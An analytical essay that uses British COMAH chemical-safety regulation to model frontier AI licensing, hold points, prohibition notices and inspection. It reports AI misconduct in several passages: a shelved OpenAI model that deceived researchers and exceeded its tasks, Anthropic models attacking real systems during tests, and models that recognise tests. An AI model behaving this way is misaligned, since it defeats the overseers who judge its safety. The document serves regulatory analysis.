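A company building a new site normally waits for the regulator's conclusions twice, before construction and before operation. When assessing machinery in a pre-construction report, the regulator looks mainly at the concept: whether the company chose an inherently safer design, what accidents are possible, and what the main equipment will have to withstand. The pre-operation report adds the detailed engineering, any significant changes to the design, and how the company will manage the hazards of commissioning, when it first brings the plant into use. The company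 does not have to repeat any information in the earlier report if that information is still valid.

HSE acknowledges that the timing of these reports limits what the assessor can see. Some sites, such as underground gas stores, open in phases over several years, and HSE suggests a rolling programme of reports for them.

Older sites have more freedom to make changes. A "new establishment" is, broadly, one that opened on or after 1 June 2015 or changed tier after that date because its inventory changed. Under regulation 10, a site that was already upper tier before then must send in the revised parts of its report before making a modification that could significantly affect its major accident hazards, but it does not have to wait for a reply. Read literally, the regulations make a plant from 2016 wait before changing its inventory, but not an identical plant from 1990. The drafters may have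 been thinking only of changes that take a site into the upper tier, but the wording is wider.

Sites that come under the regime for other reasons, such as a reclassified substance, keep running during the two years they have to send a report. If the authority then takes its full 12 months, the site will have run for three years before it receives any conclusions. Parliament would need a similar but much shorter grace period for AI models already in use when a law came into force, because developers would otherwise have to switch them all off.

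### Acceptance offshore and in Ireland

Receipt is an unusual condition for starting dangerous work. Offshore, the condition is acceptance. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which concerns an earlier version of the offshore rules, operating without an accepted case is an offence, but sending an incomplete or late one is not. The law didn't need to punish a badly written case, because the operator would lose money every day until it wrote a better one. (Even for operating without acceptance, the starting point for enforcement was only an improvement notice, which an inspector could adjust for other factors.)

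Ireland is a closer comparison, because it implements the same European directive. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) describes a procedure that ends in acceptance or rejection:

| | Great Britain | Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for replying to a new report | 12 months | 4 months |
| Requests for further information | No limit in the regulations | One, which the operator normally has a month to answer |
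| Reply after further information | No separate target | 2 months |
| Possible outcomes | Conclusions, or prohibition of operation | Acceptance, or rejection and a new report |
| When a new site may start | When it receives the conclusions | When it receives a "positive conclusion and permission" |

The Irish guidance marks each criterion with one, two or three stars. Failing a three-star criterion, such as identifying all the potential major accidents, can be enough for the report to fail. Inspectors finish the full assessment even if they find a serious fault early, so that the operator learns about every problem at once. This seems fair, because the operator has only one chance to correct them.

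An Irish inspector can reject a report for a "serious deficiency of demonstration", meaning that the operator has failed to make its case. The guidance treats this separately from a serious deficiency in the safety measures themselves, which inspectors have to assess on an inspection. An Irish company with a safe plant and a poor report can therefore be unable to start, while a British company would receive a critical letter and could go ahead.

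For most sites, there may be little difference between COMAH and a regime that requires the regulator to accept the report. A good report satisfies the regulator under either system, and a very bad one leads to months of questions. The difference matters most when the regulator has finished reading and still doesn't know whether the site is safe. Under an acceptance regime, it can withhold acceptance, and the company has to produce better evidence. Under COMAH, it must send its conclusions within a reasonable time, and the work can go ahead unless the regulator finds the measures seriously deficient.

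Regulators of frontier AI would often be in this state of doubt. Those who favour licensing have a strong point that a company should not be able to proceed just because nobody could work out whether its model was dangerous. But a regulator that must accept a report before the company can proceed may never feel sure enough to do so. If it did accept one, it could also share the blame for an accident, and the company might point to the acceptance in its defence. COMAH avoids this by leaving responsibility with the operator.

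The Irish procedure deals with part of the problem by limiting the time as well as requiring acceptance. If the company answers the request within a month and the authority meets its targets, the company will know whether it has passed or failed within seven months at most (four, plus one for its answer, plus two).

### The other permissions that a chemical site needs

A company needs permission to open a large chemical works, although the COMAH authority itself issues no licence. It usually needs hazardous substances consent, which allows it to store or use controlled substances at a particular place. The local planning authority decides whether to grant consent, with advice from HSE. Focus on Enforcement heard that the process took 6 to 12 months, and sometimes longer. Companies complained that the delays held up expansion and could lose them business.

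Many chemical manufacturers also need an environmental permit, or its equivalent in Scotland. HSE explains that permits deal with everyday leaks and spills, and COMAH with rarer and more serious events. Meeting the requirements of one regime often means meeting those of the other, which causes some duplication. In a trade body's survey, 64% of responding companies said that different inspectors dealt with the environmental side of the two regimes.

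By the time a new site opens, at least one other public body has usually had the chance to refuse it, and HSE has advised the planners on that decision. This may partly explain why Britain can manage with a regulator that gives its conclusions on a safety report instead of approving it.

AI developers need no comparable permissions. A company needs planning permission to build a data centre, but planners consider the building, its surroundings and its power supply, not what a model trained there could do. If Parliament copied the safety report alone, the wait for the regulator's conclusions would be the only check before the company went ahead.

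An AI regulator would not need to copy the planning stage, because hazardous substances consent is mainly about location, and where a dangerous model runs makes little difference to the public. But without that stage nobody could refuse permission, so the case for requiring acceptance of the safety report is stronger for AI than for chemicals.

### Where an AI hold point would fall

At a chemical works, construction is clearly separate from operation, and the site cannot have the kind of accident the regime is meant to prevent until the dangerous substances arrive. AI development has no such clear division, but any of four stages could serve as a hold point: the start of training, first use inside the company, testing with live internet access, and release.

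The start of training most resembles the start of construction. A developer could describe the planned size of the model, the capabilities it expects, its security, and the tests it will run along the way. This is the cheapest time to change the plan, but the report would contain no test results because there would be no model yet. Developers also run many experiments and keep adjusting models they have already trained. If each run had to wait for the regulator's conclusions, the regulator would spend most of its time on runs that led to no useful model. Notifying the regulator would be enough for most runs, and a report would be required only for a run that the developer expects to produce a substantially more capable model.

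First internal use is closer to the start of operation. Staff may let the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and most of Anthropic's sabotage scenarios could begin at this stage. By then the developer can report some test results and describe its monitoring. But the developer has to use the model to find out what it can do, so the rule would need an exception for a small team testing it in a closed environment, much as a chemical company has to run some of its equipment to commission it.

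The tests can themselves cause harm. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In July, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test that allowed internet access. The institute says no harm resulted. Companies run tests like these to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so a hold point at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

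A hold point for testing with live internet access would have covered the institute's test, but it might not have covered Anthropic's, because nobody at Anthropic had planned to give the models access. A better rule would apply to any test in which a model is encouraged to attack something, and would require the tester to show that the environment is really closed. It would also have to bind outside testers, including government ones. In October Anthropic imposed its own hold point by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

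Release is the easiest stage to define and enforce. The developer has its full test results by then, and the public will notice if it releases a model without waiting. Release is also the last chance to stop a model whose weights the company intends to publish, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can offer it to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The weakness of a hold point at release is that it can't prevent harm that occurs earlier.

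The best arrangement would probably use two hold points, as COMAH does for a new site. The developer would send its main report before using a new model widely inside the company or testing its ability to attack real systems, and a supplement before release. The supplement would cover what the developer had learned since the main report and the risks that arise only once customers use the model, such as attempts to get past the safeguards. A model could still cause harm during training or closed testing, but by then the regulator would at least have a notification and know whom to contact.

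### What happens during the wait

A year's wait is tolerable for a chemical plant that will run for decades, but it could be longer than an AI model's time at the frontier.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continues for t months, time horizons will grow by a factor of

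2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Wait | Growth in time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5-fold | 40 hours |
| 4 months (British target for a lightly revised report, and Irish target) | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
| 6 months (British target for more significant revisions) | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 12 months (British target for a new report) | 10-fold | about 270 hours |

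These figures measure capability, and risk does not rise in proportion to it. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long may be no more dangerous if its safeguards have improved, or much more dangerous if it has crossed some threshold. The trend in task length could also slow down or speed up.

A model's surroundings change while the regulator examines its safety report, even though the model itself gets no more capable. Competitors outside the regime may have released stronger models, so that holding this one back no longer protects anyone. Attackers may have better tools for getting past its safeguards. The developer will probably have trained a successor, which its staff can use freely if the only hold point is at release. With a 12-month wait, the models inside the company could have time horizons ten times as long as those of publicly available models. Outsiders would then know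 much less about what the most capable systems were doing.

Copying the British targets would be a mistake, even for someone who wants AI companies to slow down, because a slowdown should be a reasoned decision rather than a side effect of how long the regulator takes to respond.

### Shorter deadlines, staged reports and families of models

The simplest remedy is to examine reports faster. The Irish target suggests that a regulator can examine a new chemical safety report in a third of the time the British authority allows, though Ireland is smaller and presumably has fewer reports. The British target may also be longer partly because of the queue, since Britton writes that most of the hundreds of first reports under COMAH 1999 had arrived by February 2001. A regulator with fewer than a dozen AI developers would have no such queue. It would have to reply in about two months to keep time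 horizons from growing 1.5-fold during the wait.

Two months is a short time to examine a document of nearly 200 pages about a technology that nobody fully understands, particularly if the regulator wants to run its own tests. The regulator would have to do much of the work before the report arrived. The pre-receipt meeting would help, but a single meeting six months in advance would be too early, since the developer might not yet know what the model could do. Regular contact during training would be better, with the regulator's testers getting access to the model as soon as the developer's did.

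The effect of a short deadline depends on what happens when it expires. If the company may start once it receives the regulator's conclusions, whatever they are, a regulator that runs out of time can only send a vague letter. If the company needs acceptance, the same regulator will be tempted to refuse. The rules could also let the company start unless the regulator objects within a fixed period, as the offshore rules do for work on a well. This gives the company certainty, but an understaffed regulator would let through reports it had barely read. The regulator should therefore be able to object because the report doesn't give it enough to judge, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

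Staged reports would give the regulator less to read. Much of a developer's case concerns the company: its security, its monitoring, who can stop a project, and how it investigates incidents. The regulator could examine this part once, re-examine it when it changed, and read a shorter supplement for each model. COMAH already works partly this way, since operators needn't resend information that is still valid and assessors can mark a criterion as previously met.

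Relying on "previously met" would be dangerous in AI regulation. If a steel vessel met a design standard five years ago, inspectors can measure how much it has corroded since. But a test that showed one AI model to be harmless may show nothing about the next, because the test is too easy for the new model or the new model detects that it is being tested. The regulator could safely carry over its findings about who is in charge of security, but it should re-examine every argument that depends on what the model cannot do.

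A report could also cover a family of models. The developer would state an upper limit on their capabilities and show that its safeguards were good enough for any model below it. New versions within the limit could go ahead without another wait, but a model above it would need a revised report. Buhl and colleagues sketched a margin for better tools and further training, and this approach would extend it to new models.

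The arithmetic shows how large the margin would have to be. If the limit on time horizon is m times the level when the developer sends its report, and METR's trend holds, the margin lasts

3.6 × log₂ m months

A fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months. If the regulator takes two months to reply, the developer has a little over five months to release new models before it needs new conclusions. If the regulator takes four months, the developer has about three. With a 12-month examination, the models would outgrow the report several months before the conclusions arrived, and the developer would need a margin of more than tenfold to have any time left for new releases.

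A wide margin makes the examination more useful to the developer, but it also makes the safety argument harder to believe. The developer would have to show that its safeguards could cope with models that nobody had built or tested, and the further those models were from existing ones, the more the argument would rest on guesswork. A twofold margin seems more defensible, but it lasts only 3.6 months. The limit should also refer to dangerous capabilities, such as how much help a model gives with weapons, because two models with the same time horizon could differ greatly in these.

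A family report would suit the many small updates that developers make to a model and the cheaper versions they derive from it. For a model that is well ahead of its predecessors, the regulator would still need to see results from that model, and the developer would have to wait while the regulator read them.

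## The duty to prohibit operation when measures are seriously deficient

The competent authority cannot reject a safety report, but it can stop a site from operating. Regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* gives the authority this power and sometimes obliges it to act. The regulation covers both lower and upper tier sites, and applies whether or not the authority is examining a report.

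### Regulation 23, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the authority must prohibit a site from operating or starting to operate if the operator's measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are "seriously deficient". The prohibition can cover the whole site or part of it, such as one storage tank. The test comes from Article 19 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the Seveso III directive, so regulators across the European Union apply it too.

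The regulations do not define "seriously deficient", so the authority must judge whether a site's measures meet that description. If it concludes that they do, it must prohibit operation, even if closing the site would be expensive or unpopular. But an inspector who thinks closure would be excessive can call the same measures poor rather than seriously deficient.

Paragraph 1 is about the measures on the site, so a muddled report is not in itself a ground for prohibition. Under paragraph 2, the authority may prohibit operation, but doesn't have to, if an operator misses the deadline for a notification, report or other required information. This power does not clearly cover an operator that submits a very poor report on time.

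Paragraph 3 requires the notice to give reasons and the date when it takes effect, and lets the authority withdraw the notice in writing. It sets no deadline for the effective date. Stopping a chemical process abruptly can itself be dangerous, so a later date is sometimes safer. Being able to choose the date also lets the authority soften a duty that looks absolute.

Within four months of an inspection, the authority must tell the operator its conclusions and the actions it requires. Under paragraph 4, when the authority later considers whether the operator's measures are seriously deficient, it must take account of any serious failure to carry out those actions. An operator that has ignored a warning about a corroded pipe is therefore closer to prohibition than one with an identical pipe that nobody has inspected. Paragraph 5 requires the operator to comply with a notice, and paragraph 6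 gives it a right of appeal.

### How it differs from an ordinary notice

Inspectors had the power to stop dangerous work long before COMAH. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury may serve a prohibition notice. For less urgent problems, an inspector can serve an improvement notice under section 21, and work usually continues while the operator fixes them.

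| | Improvement notice (section 21) | Prohibition notice (section 22) | Regulation 23 notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who serves it | An inspector | An inspector | The competent authority |
| Ground | A breach of health and safety law | A risk of serious personal injury | Seriously deficient measures, or a missing document |
| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes for seriously deficient measures, no for a missing document |
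| What the operator must do | Remedy the breach by a set date | Stop the activity until it has remedied the problem | Stop operating, or not start |
| When the regulator can withdraw it | Before the set date | Before it takes effect, so never if it is immediate | At any time |
| Effect of an appeal | Suspends the notice | None, unless the tribunal suspends the notice | None, unless the tribunal suspends the notice |

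Regulation 23 is wider than section 22 in one respect, because COMAH's definition of a major accident includes serious danger to the environment. Section 22 does not cover a leak that would poison a river without injuring anyone. But section 22 is simpler to use, because one inspector can stop the work on the spot without making a finding about the site's measures as a whole. An inspector who finds an obviously dangerous pipe may well choose section 22 even on a COMAH site.

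### Appeals and the Chevron case

An operator has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel, confirm or change the notice. The tribunal forms its own view of the facts, with due regard to the inspector's expertise. Unless the tribunal suspends the notice, an operator that carries on working while the appeal is pending commits an offence, even if the tribunal later decides that the notice was mistaken.

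In April 2013, inspectors visited Chevron's North Sea installation, decided that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, removed the metalwork that July and sent it for testing. In March 2014, experts reported that all of it had passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

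The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore these results because nobody could have had them on the day of the visit. The Court of Appeal in England had taken that view in an earlier case, reasoning that an inspector may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. The Scottish courts disagreed, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court sided with them. It held that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal can consider any evidence that helps show the actual risk when the inspector served the notice. Otherwise a company could remain bound by a notice about a danger that had never existed, since an inspector cannot withdraw a notice that takes immediate effect.

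The court did not think this would make inspectors timid. They often have to act urgently on incomplete information, and it is no criticism of them if later tests contradict their decision. An inspector might even feel freer to act, knowing that a tribunal can correct a mistake.

Appeals against a regulation 23 notice follow the same procedure, so the ruling very probably applies to them. One of the court's reasons is weaker there, because the competent authority can withdraw its own notice when it sees convincing new evidence. The ruling is also limited in a way that would matter for AI, because the tribunal assesses the position on the day of the notice. Repairs an operator makes afterwards are therefore a reason to lift the notice but do not show that it was wrong.

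Suppose a regulator had served a notice on Anthropic while its biological classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. Anthropic later searched what contractors had typed and found no clearly concerning misuse, and under the Chevron ruling it could have put that finding to a tribunal. It should not have won on that basis, because switching off the classifiers made the safety measures deficient whether or not anyone misused the model, just as a gas alarm that has been switched off is deficient even if no gas escapes.

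If the dispute were about a model's behaviour, the developer would need to keep an exact copy of the model from the day of the notice, as Chevron kept its metalwork. Testing the copy would be easy, but agreeing on what the results meant would be hard, because AI has no equivalent of a British Standard strength test. Delay would also be a problem, since Chevron's test report came about 11 months after the notice. If METR's trend holds, the time horizons of the best models grow about eightfold in that time, so a developer that won its appeal might no longer want to release the model.

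### What counts as an offence

Breaking any relevant requirement of COMAH is an offence under section 33(1)(c) of the 1974 Act. This covers an operator that ignores a regulation 23 notice, fails to take all measures necessary, or never sends its safety report. The authority can therefore prosecute without prohibiting operation, or do both.

The Environment Agency's policy for England, *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, which it last updated in April 2026, lists three standard responses: a warning, a formal caution and prosecution. HSE or ONR normally leads where the danger is to people, and the Environment Agency where it is to the environment. After a major accident they should look to COMAH before environmental permitting law. The policy also warns that a court may see duplication if prosecutors charge a company with failing to take all measures necessary and, under its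 environmental permit, with failing to use the best available technique. (The policy calls the first of these a breach of regulation 4. That was its number in COMAH 1999, and it is now in regulation 5.)

Chemical Industry Journal's *COMAH Enforcement Data Points to a Growing Focus on Pollution Prevention* describes prosecutions as relatively infrequent and says that operators more often get into trouble over pollution and breaches of environmental permits.

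### How often regulators prohibit operation

Britain does not appear to publish a count of regulation 23 notices. The *Performance Report 2016/17* of the COMAH Strategic Forum, a joint body of regulators, industry and unions, charts the enforcement notices that COMAH sites received from 2012 to 2016, but its text gives no separate figure for regulation 23. The report also shows that the authority often uses lighter measures. In 2016/17, when there were 884 COMAH sites, it raised 1,236 "regulatory actions", which require a site to fix something within a set time but do not amount to an enforcement notice.

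Better figures are available for the EU. The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that nine of the 27 member states prohibited the operation of 67 sites from 2019 to 2022 because of seriously deficient measures. These figures exclude Britain. Over the four years, that is 0.6% of the 11,059 sites under the directive, or roughly one site in 660 each year. At the same rate, Britain would have one or two prohibitions a year.

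Britain's rate may not be the same, because countries enforce the directive very differently. Eighteen member states reported no prohibitions. In the four years before that, most countries also reported none, and the Netherlands and Romania together accounted for 93% of the 8,207 coercive measures of all kinds. For 2012 to 2014, Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017) found that regulators could issue fines, remedial orders and closure orders but did so only "in limited instances".

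### Does the threat work, or is the threshold too high?

These numbers may be low because operators fix serious problems before the authority has to act. The UK Supreme Court took this view of ordinary prohibition notices. A notice can disrupt work, cost money, and damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning contracts, so employers have good reason to keep systems that let them show an inspector that all is well. HSE told the court that companies very often appeal just to stay off its public database of notices. An operator may also shut down a unit voluntarily when an inspector threatens a notice, and counts of notices would not include that shutdown.

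The less comfortable explanation is that regulators tolerate conditions that ought to count as seriously deficient. In 2013 the competent authority told Focus on Enforcement that roughly 950 COMAH sites had about 100 serious incidents a year, around half of them precursors to something that could have affected large numbers of people. The authority also believed that cost-cutting had raised the risk of a major accident at some sites. It said it had responded with closer scrutiny, but did not mention closures.

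The duty to prohibit may even contribute to this. If a finding of serious deficiency must lead to closure, an inspector who would prefer a milder remedy has a reason not to make the finding. A discretionary power would let the inspector describe the fault frankly and then choose a response, but it would also let a company or a minister lobby for leniency after the finding.

The figures cannot show which explanation is right, partly because inspectors can use section 22 instead. A serious incident also does not prove that the site's measures were seriously deficient, since good measures sometimes fail and may have kept the incident from getting worse. A better test would be to check, for each major accident, whether inspectors had already found the relevant fault and decided against a prohibition. If that had happened often, the threshold would be too high. Until someone does this, the low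 numbers offer little reassurance.

An AI regulator would have even fewer cases to draw on. With ten developers and the EU's rate of prohibition, it would serve one notice every 66 years. AI developers might well deserve more notices than chemical companies do, but the regulator could still go so long without using the power that nobody would know whether it was willing to. It would probably need to use partial prohibitions regularly, since they cost everyone less and would make the threat of a full prohibition more credible.

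### What "seriously deficient" could mean for AI

A workable approach would be to look at the developer's own safety argument and ask whether a safeguard that it depends on is missing or broken, with nothing independent to take its place. Some possible examples:

| | Probably seriously deficient | Probably a case for an improvement notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Many staff and contractors could copy the weights of a model that helps people make weapons, and nobody would notice | The company is late in checking which staff still need access |
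| Misuse safeguards | Nothing blocks or records dangerous requests on a service with thousands of users | The classifiers work, but the company last tested them against older methods of attack |
| Alignment | A model has repeatedly exceeded its instructions in tests, and the company is about to give it wide access without effective monitoring | Monitoring works, but staff take too long to review the alerts |

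Serious deficiency is easier to judge in security and misuse because an inspector can check whether a control exists and try to defeat it. Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have counted as seriously deficient while the classifiers and logging were off. The regulator could have limited the prohibition to those platforms, and Anthropic could have resumed using them once it corrected the setting. But the regulator would first have had to find the gap, which Anthropic itself had missed.

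A misaligned model, such as one that deceives its testers, is more like a hazardous substance such as phosgene than a deficient safety measure such as a faulty valve. COMAH lets companies keep phosgene if they contain it well enough. A similar AI law could let a developer study a deceptive model in a closed environment but prohibit its release. The regulator would have to judge whether the measures are adequate for what the model might do in a particular use.

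This duty works only if somebody knows which measures would be enough. A critic could argue that nobody can yet show that a very capable model is aligned, so every frontier developer's measures are seriously deficient. If the regulator agreed, it would have to close the whole industry, because the duty is worded as "must". A developer could reply that it uses the best methods available, and that measures cannot be deficient when no better ones exist.

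A developer has a weak defence if it argues only that no competitor has better safety measures. If a company proposed to store a new explosive that nobody knew how to keep stable, the lack of a better method would be a reason not to store it. But prohibiting operation whenever the best available measures are inadequate would turn a power meant for exceptional cases into a general ban, which a regulator is unlikely to impose while "seriously deficient" is undefined. Parliament would have to decide whether the best available measures can still be seriously deficient, and write the answer into the law.

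### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. The model was also expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would have made this behaviour more dangerous.

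Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had described the model as falling short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop a release without a regulator forcing it to, and that internal tests can catch at least some bad behaviour.

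The decision is weaker evidence that developers can be left to stop themselves. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A company that had fallen behind its competitors and had nothing else ready would have found the same decision much harder. OpenAI also ran the tests and chose the standard, which it could have lowered without telling anyone.

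A regulator's knowledge of the model would have depended on when OpenAI had to report. If the only hold point had been at release, OpenAI might have cancelled the launch before sending anything, and the regulator would have learned about the model from the press. If OpenAI had needed to report before wide internal use, the regulator would have known which capabilities OpenAI expected and what monitoring it had planned. It would have learned about the deception only if the law also required developers to report serious test failures promptly. COMAH requires operators to report major accidents, and an AI version would need to extend this to near misses in testing.

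If OpenAI had decided to go ahead, a regulator with those results could have prohibited the release on the ground that OpenAI had no adequate measures against behaviour it had already seen. OpenAI could have appealed, but the model would have stayed off the market during the appeal unless the tribunal suspended the notice. A cautious regulator might still have let through a model that OpenAI held back, because something that doesn't "quite" meet a company's standard may be well short of seriously deficient.

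Cancelling the release also left two questions that a regulator should have pursued. The first concerns use inside the company, where a model can act beyond its instructions whether or not customers can buy it. The second concerns a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Had OpenAI removed the cause of the deception, or had the later model merely become better at recognising tests? Under paragraph 4 of regulation 23, if the regulator had told OpenAI after the first model what it needed to fix, a serious failure to do so would count against the later model.

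### Models that nobody can recall

A prohibition notice works on a chemical site because the operator controls the plant. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies. The regulator could order the developer to take down the download page, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them, share them and remove the model's safeguards. In theory the regulator could treat each person with a copy as an operator and serve them a notice, but it would not know who most of them were, and many would be abroad.

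The ability to stop a model makes a large difference to the expected harm. Suppose that a flaw in a model causes harm at a steady rate. Then

expected harm = probability of the flaw × harm per month × months until the harm stops

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 2% chance of having the flaw, that someone would discover it after three months, and that people would use the model for three years if nobody stopped them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it on discovery, the expected harm is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 months' worth. If the developer has published the weights, it is 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 months' worth, or 12 times as much. For the expected harm to be the same, the open model's chance of having the flaw would have to be about 0.17%. The real ratio could be higher, since nobody can monitor how people use an open model, or lower, if the flaw can be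 fixed and most users install the fix.

A regulator that applied the "seriously deficient" test in the same way to open and hosted models would be too lenient with the open ones or too strict with the hosted ones. An open model's measures at release have to be good enough for as long as people use it, and the developer should have to assume that users will remove any safeguards built into the weights. Many open models have limited enough capabilities to pass easily. For one that doesn't, the regulator would need to intervene before publication, when a prohibition can still prevent the harm.

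Theft creates the same problem, even though no one decided to take the risk. A prohibition notice would not stop the thief, and serving one on the developer after the theft could do more harm than good. If criminals were using a stolen model to find weaknesses in software, shutting down the original would take it away from the companies using it to repair those weaknesses. A power to order specific steps, such as warning likely targets, would be more useful to the regulator. Prohibition helps mainly before a theft, by stopping a developer with poor security from training or keeping a model worth stealing.

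### When customers depend on the model

A prohibition also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Focus on Enforcement noted in 2013 that the number of chlorine manufacturers in Britain had fallen from several to one over ten years. Regulation 23 makes no exception for a site that the country relies on, so if that manufacturer's measures had become seriously deficient, the authority would have had to either cut off the only domestic supply or find a reason not to call the deficiency serious.

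A popular AI model could put a regulator in a similar position. Businesses build products around a particular model, and a hospital or bank that suddenly lost access to it might make dangerous mistakes while switching to another. The larger the developer's share of the market, the more reluctant the regulator would be to serve a notice, and the developer would know this.

AI developers have options that a chemical company lacks. A developer can often return customers to an earlier version of the model within hours, if it has kept that version running. It can also switch off only the dangerous part, for example by ending the model's internet access or blocking questions about biology. Regulation 23 already allows a notice to cover part of an operation and to take effect on a later date, and both features would be more useful for AI than for chemicals. A later date is risky, though, if the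 notice reveals a weakness that attackers can exploit until then.

A developer could prepare for a prohibition by naming a fallback version of its model in its emergency plan and testing the switch to it. The regulator could require this before release, as part of the measures the developer has to demonstrate. A developer with no safe way to withdraw its model would then have to correct that deficiency before the model had any customers.

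## Inspection, revision and public information after the conclusions

Prohibition is rare, so most operators deal with the competent authority mainly through its inspections. This phase of supervision begins with the conclusions letter, because until then the authority has assessed little more than a written argument.

Regulation 25 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires the authority to plan inspections of every COMAH site, whether or not the operator has sent a safety report. Lower tier sites are therefore inspected too, and an operator can't delay an inspection by sending its report late. Inspectors must systematically examine the operator's equipment, organisation and management, and make sure that the safety report "adequately reflects the conditions in the establishment".

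### How the authority ranks sites

According to HSE's *Performance and Recognition Framework*, each site gets one letter from A to D for danger to people and another for danger to the environment. A site ranked AB is in the top band for people and the second for the environment. The bands depend on things that seldom change, such as the substances, the processes, the number of people nearby and any route by which a spill could reach a river. Sites in band A get at least one inspection a year, and the others may get fewer.

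The operator's record then affects how often and how thoroughly inspectors examine the site. Past enforcement counts most, followed by failure to carry out actions that inspectors required. A poor score stands even if the operator has agreed an improvement plan, because the score reflects the site's current condition.

An operator can sometimes reduce the planned inspection by sharing an audit from an outside body. HSE asks whether the audit dealt with major accidents, how much experience the auditors have with similar sites, and who employs them. It prefers no more than three years between audits. The operator must hand over the full audit report, including the faults the auditors found.

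Bands would be little use for AI, because a regulator with fewer than a dozen developers would put them all in band A. The regulator could instead rank the activities within each company. A new model that writes code with wide permissions inside the company would get more attention than an old one that answers customers' questions. Taking a company's record into account would work as well as it does for chemicals.

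### Planned visits and required actions

Each January the authority sends operators a draft "intervention plan" for the sites it intends to inspect, and finalises it by the end of March. According to HSE, the plan gives the topics, timing and estimated hours, and should contain no surprises. Inspectors look at a sample of the safety measures, mainly those that matter most and are most likely to fail. They also cover national topics such as ageing plant. HSE publishes its scoring guides for these topics, so operators can score themselves before the visit.

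The inspector aims to send a report within four weeks. The operator then has four weeks to say how it will correct any breaches, and the authority takes up to four more weeks to reply. Inspectors check that the operator has completed the required actions, but they do not follow up recommendations that go beyond the law. If they find an important breach, regulation 25 requires another inspection within six months. A serious failure to act also counts against the operator when the authority considers prohibition.

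Advance notice of an inspection does little harm at a chemical works, because an operator can't replace a corroded tank in the week before, and any overdue maintenance the visit prompts is a benefit. But an AI developer could switch on a missing safeguard in minutes and switch it off again after the visit. Its inspectors would therefore need records for the whole period since the last visit, and should sometimes arrive without notice, which regulation 25 does not forbid.

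The COMAH timetable would also be too slow for frontier AI. The authority allows six to nine months between assessing a report and first inspecting the site. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of the best models would grow 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold in that period, and the developer might already have retired the model described in the report. An AI regulator should inspect while it is still examining the report, so that the inspectors' findings can affect its conclusions.

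### What an inspector would look at inside an AI developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies still use public information and products that anyone can try. It proposes audits in which outsiders check a developer's safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", and keep checking as the company develops and deploys its systems. It warns that developers who share such information can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR had better access for its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic could have vetoed one of them. If a law copied HSE's rule on outside audits, the regulator would receive the full review even if the developer kept it from the public.

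*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company. They could test unreleased models, watch how staff design and run training, and compare what the company does with its published safety framework. Some developers may be more willing to show sensitive material to people on site than to send it outside the company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists embedded audit teams, automated auditors, and protected channels for whistleblowers. It compares the embedded teams to compliance monitors in finance.

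The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards illustrates what an inspector could do with such access. Suppose the safety report lists the routes to the models and says that classifiers screen them all. The inspector could compare the list with access records and match each route to its logs. The contractor platforms would have stood out as a route with many users and no classifier logs. The inspector could then send a harmless test phrase through each route to see whether the classifiers caught it, much as a chemical inspector might ask to see an alarm tested.

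Sampling might have missed the gap. Suppose a developer has 40 routes and one is unprotected. An inspector who tests 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Over four visits, with a new random sample each time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Chemical inspectors have to sample because testing equipment takes time, but software could test all 40 routes every day. The regulator could require this and have its inspectors check that the automatic test works.

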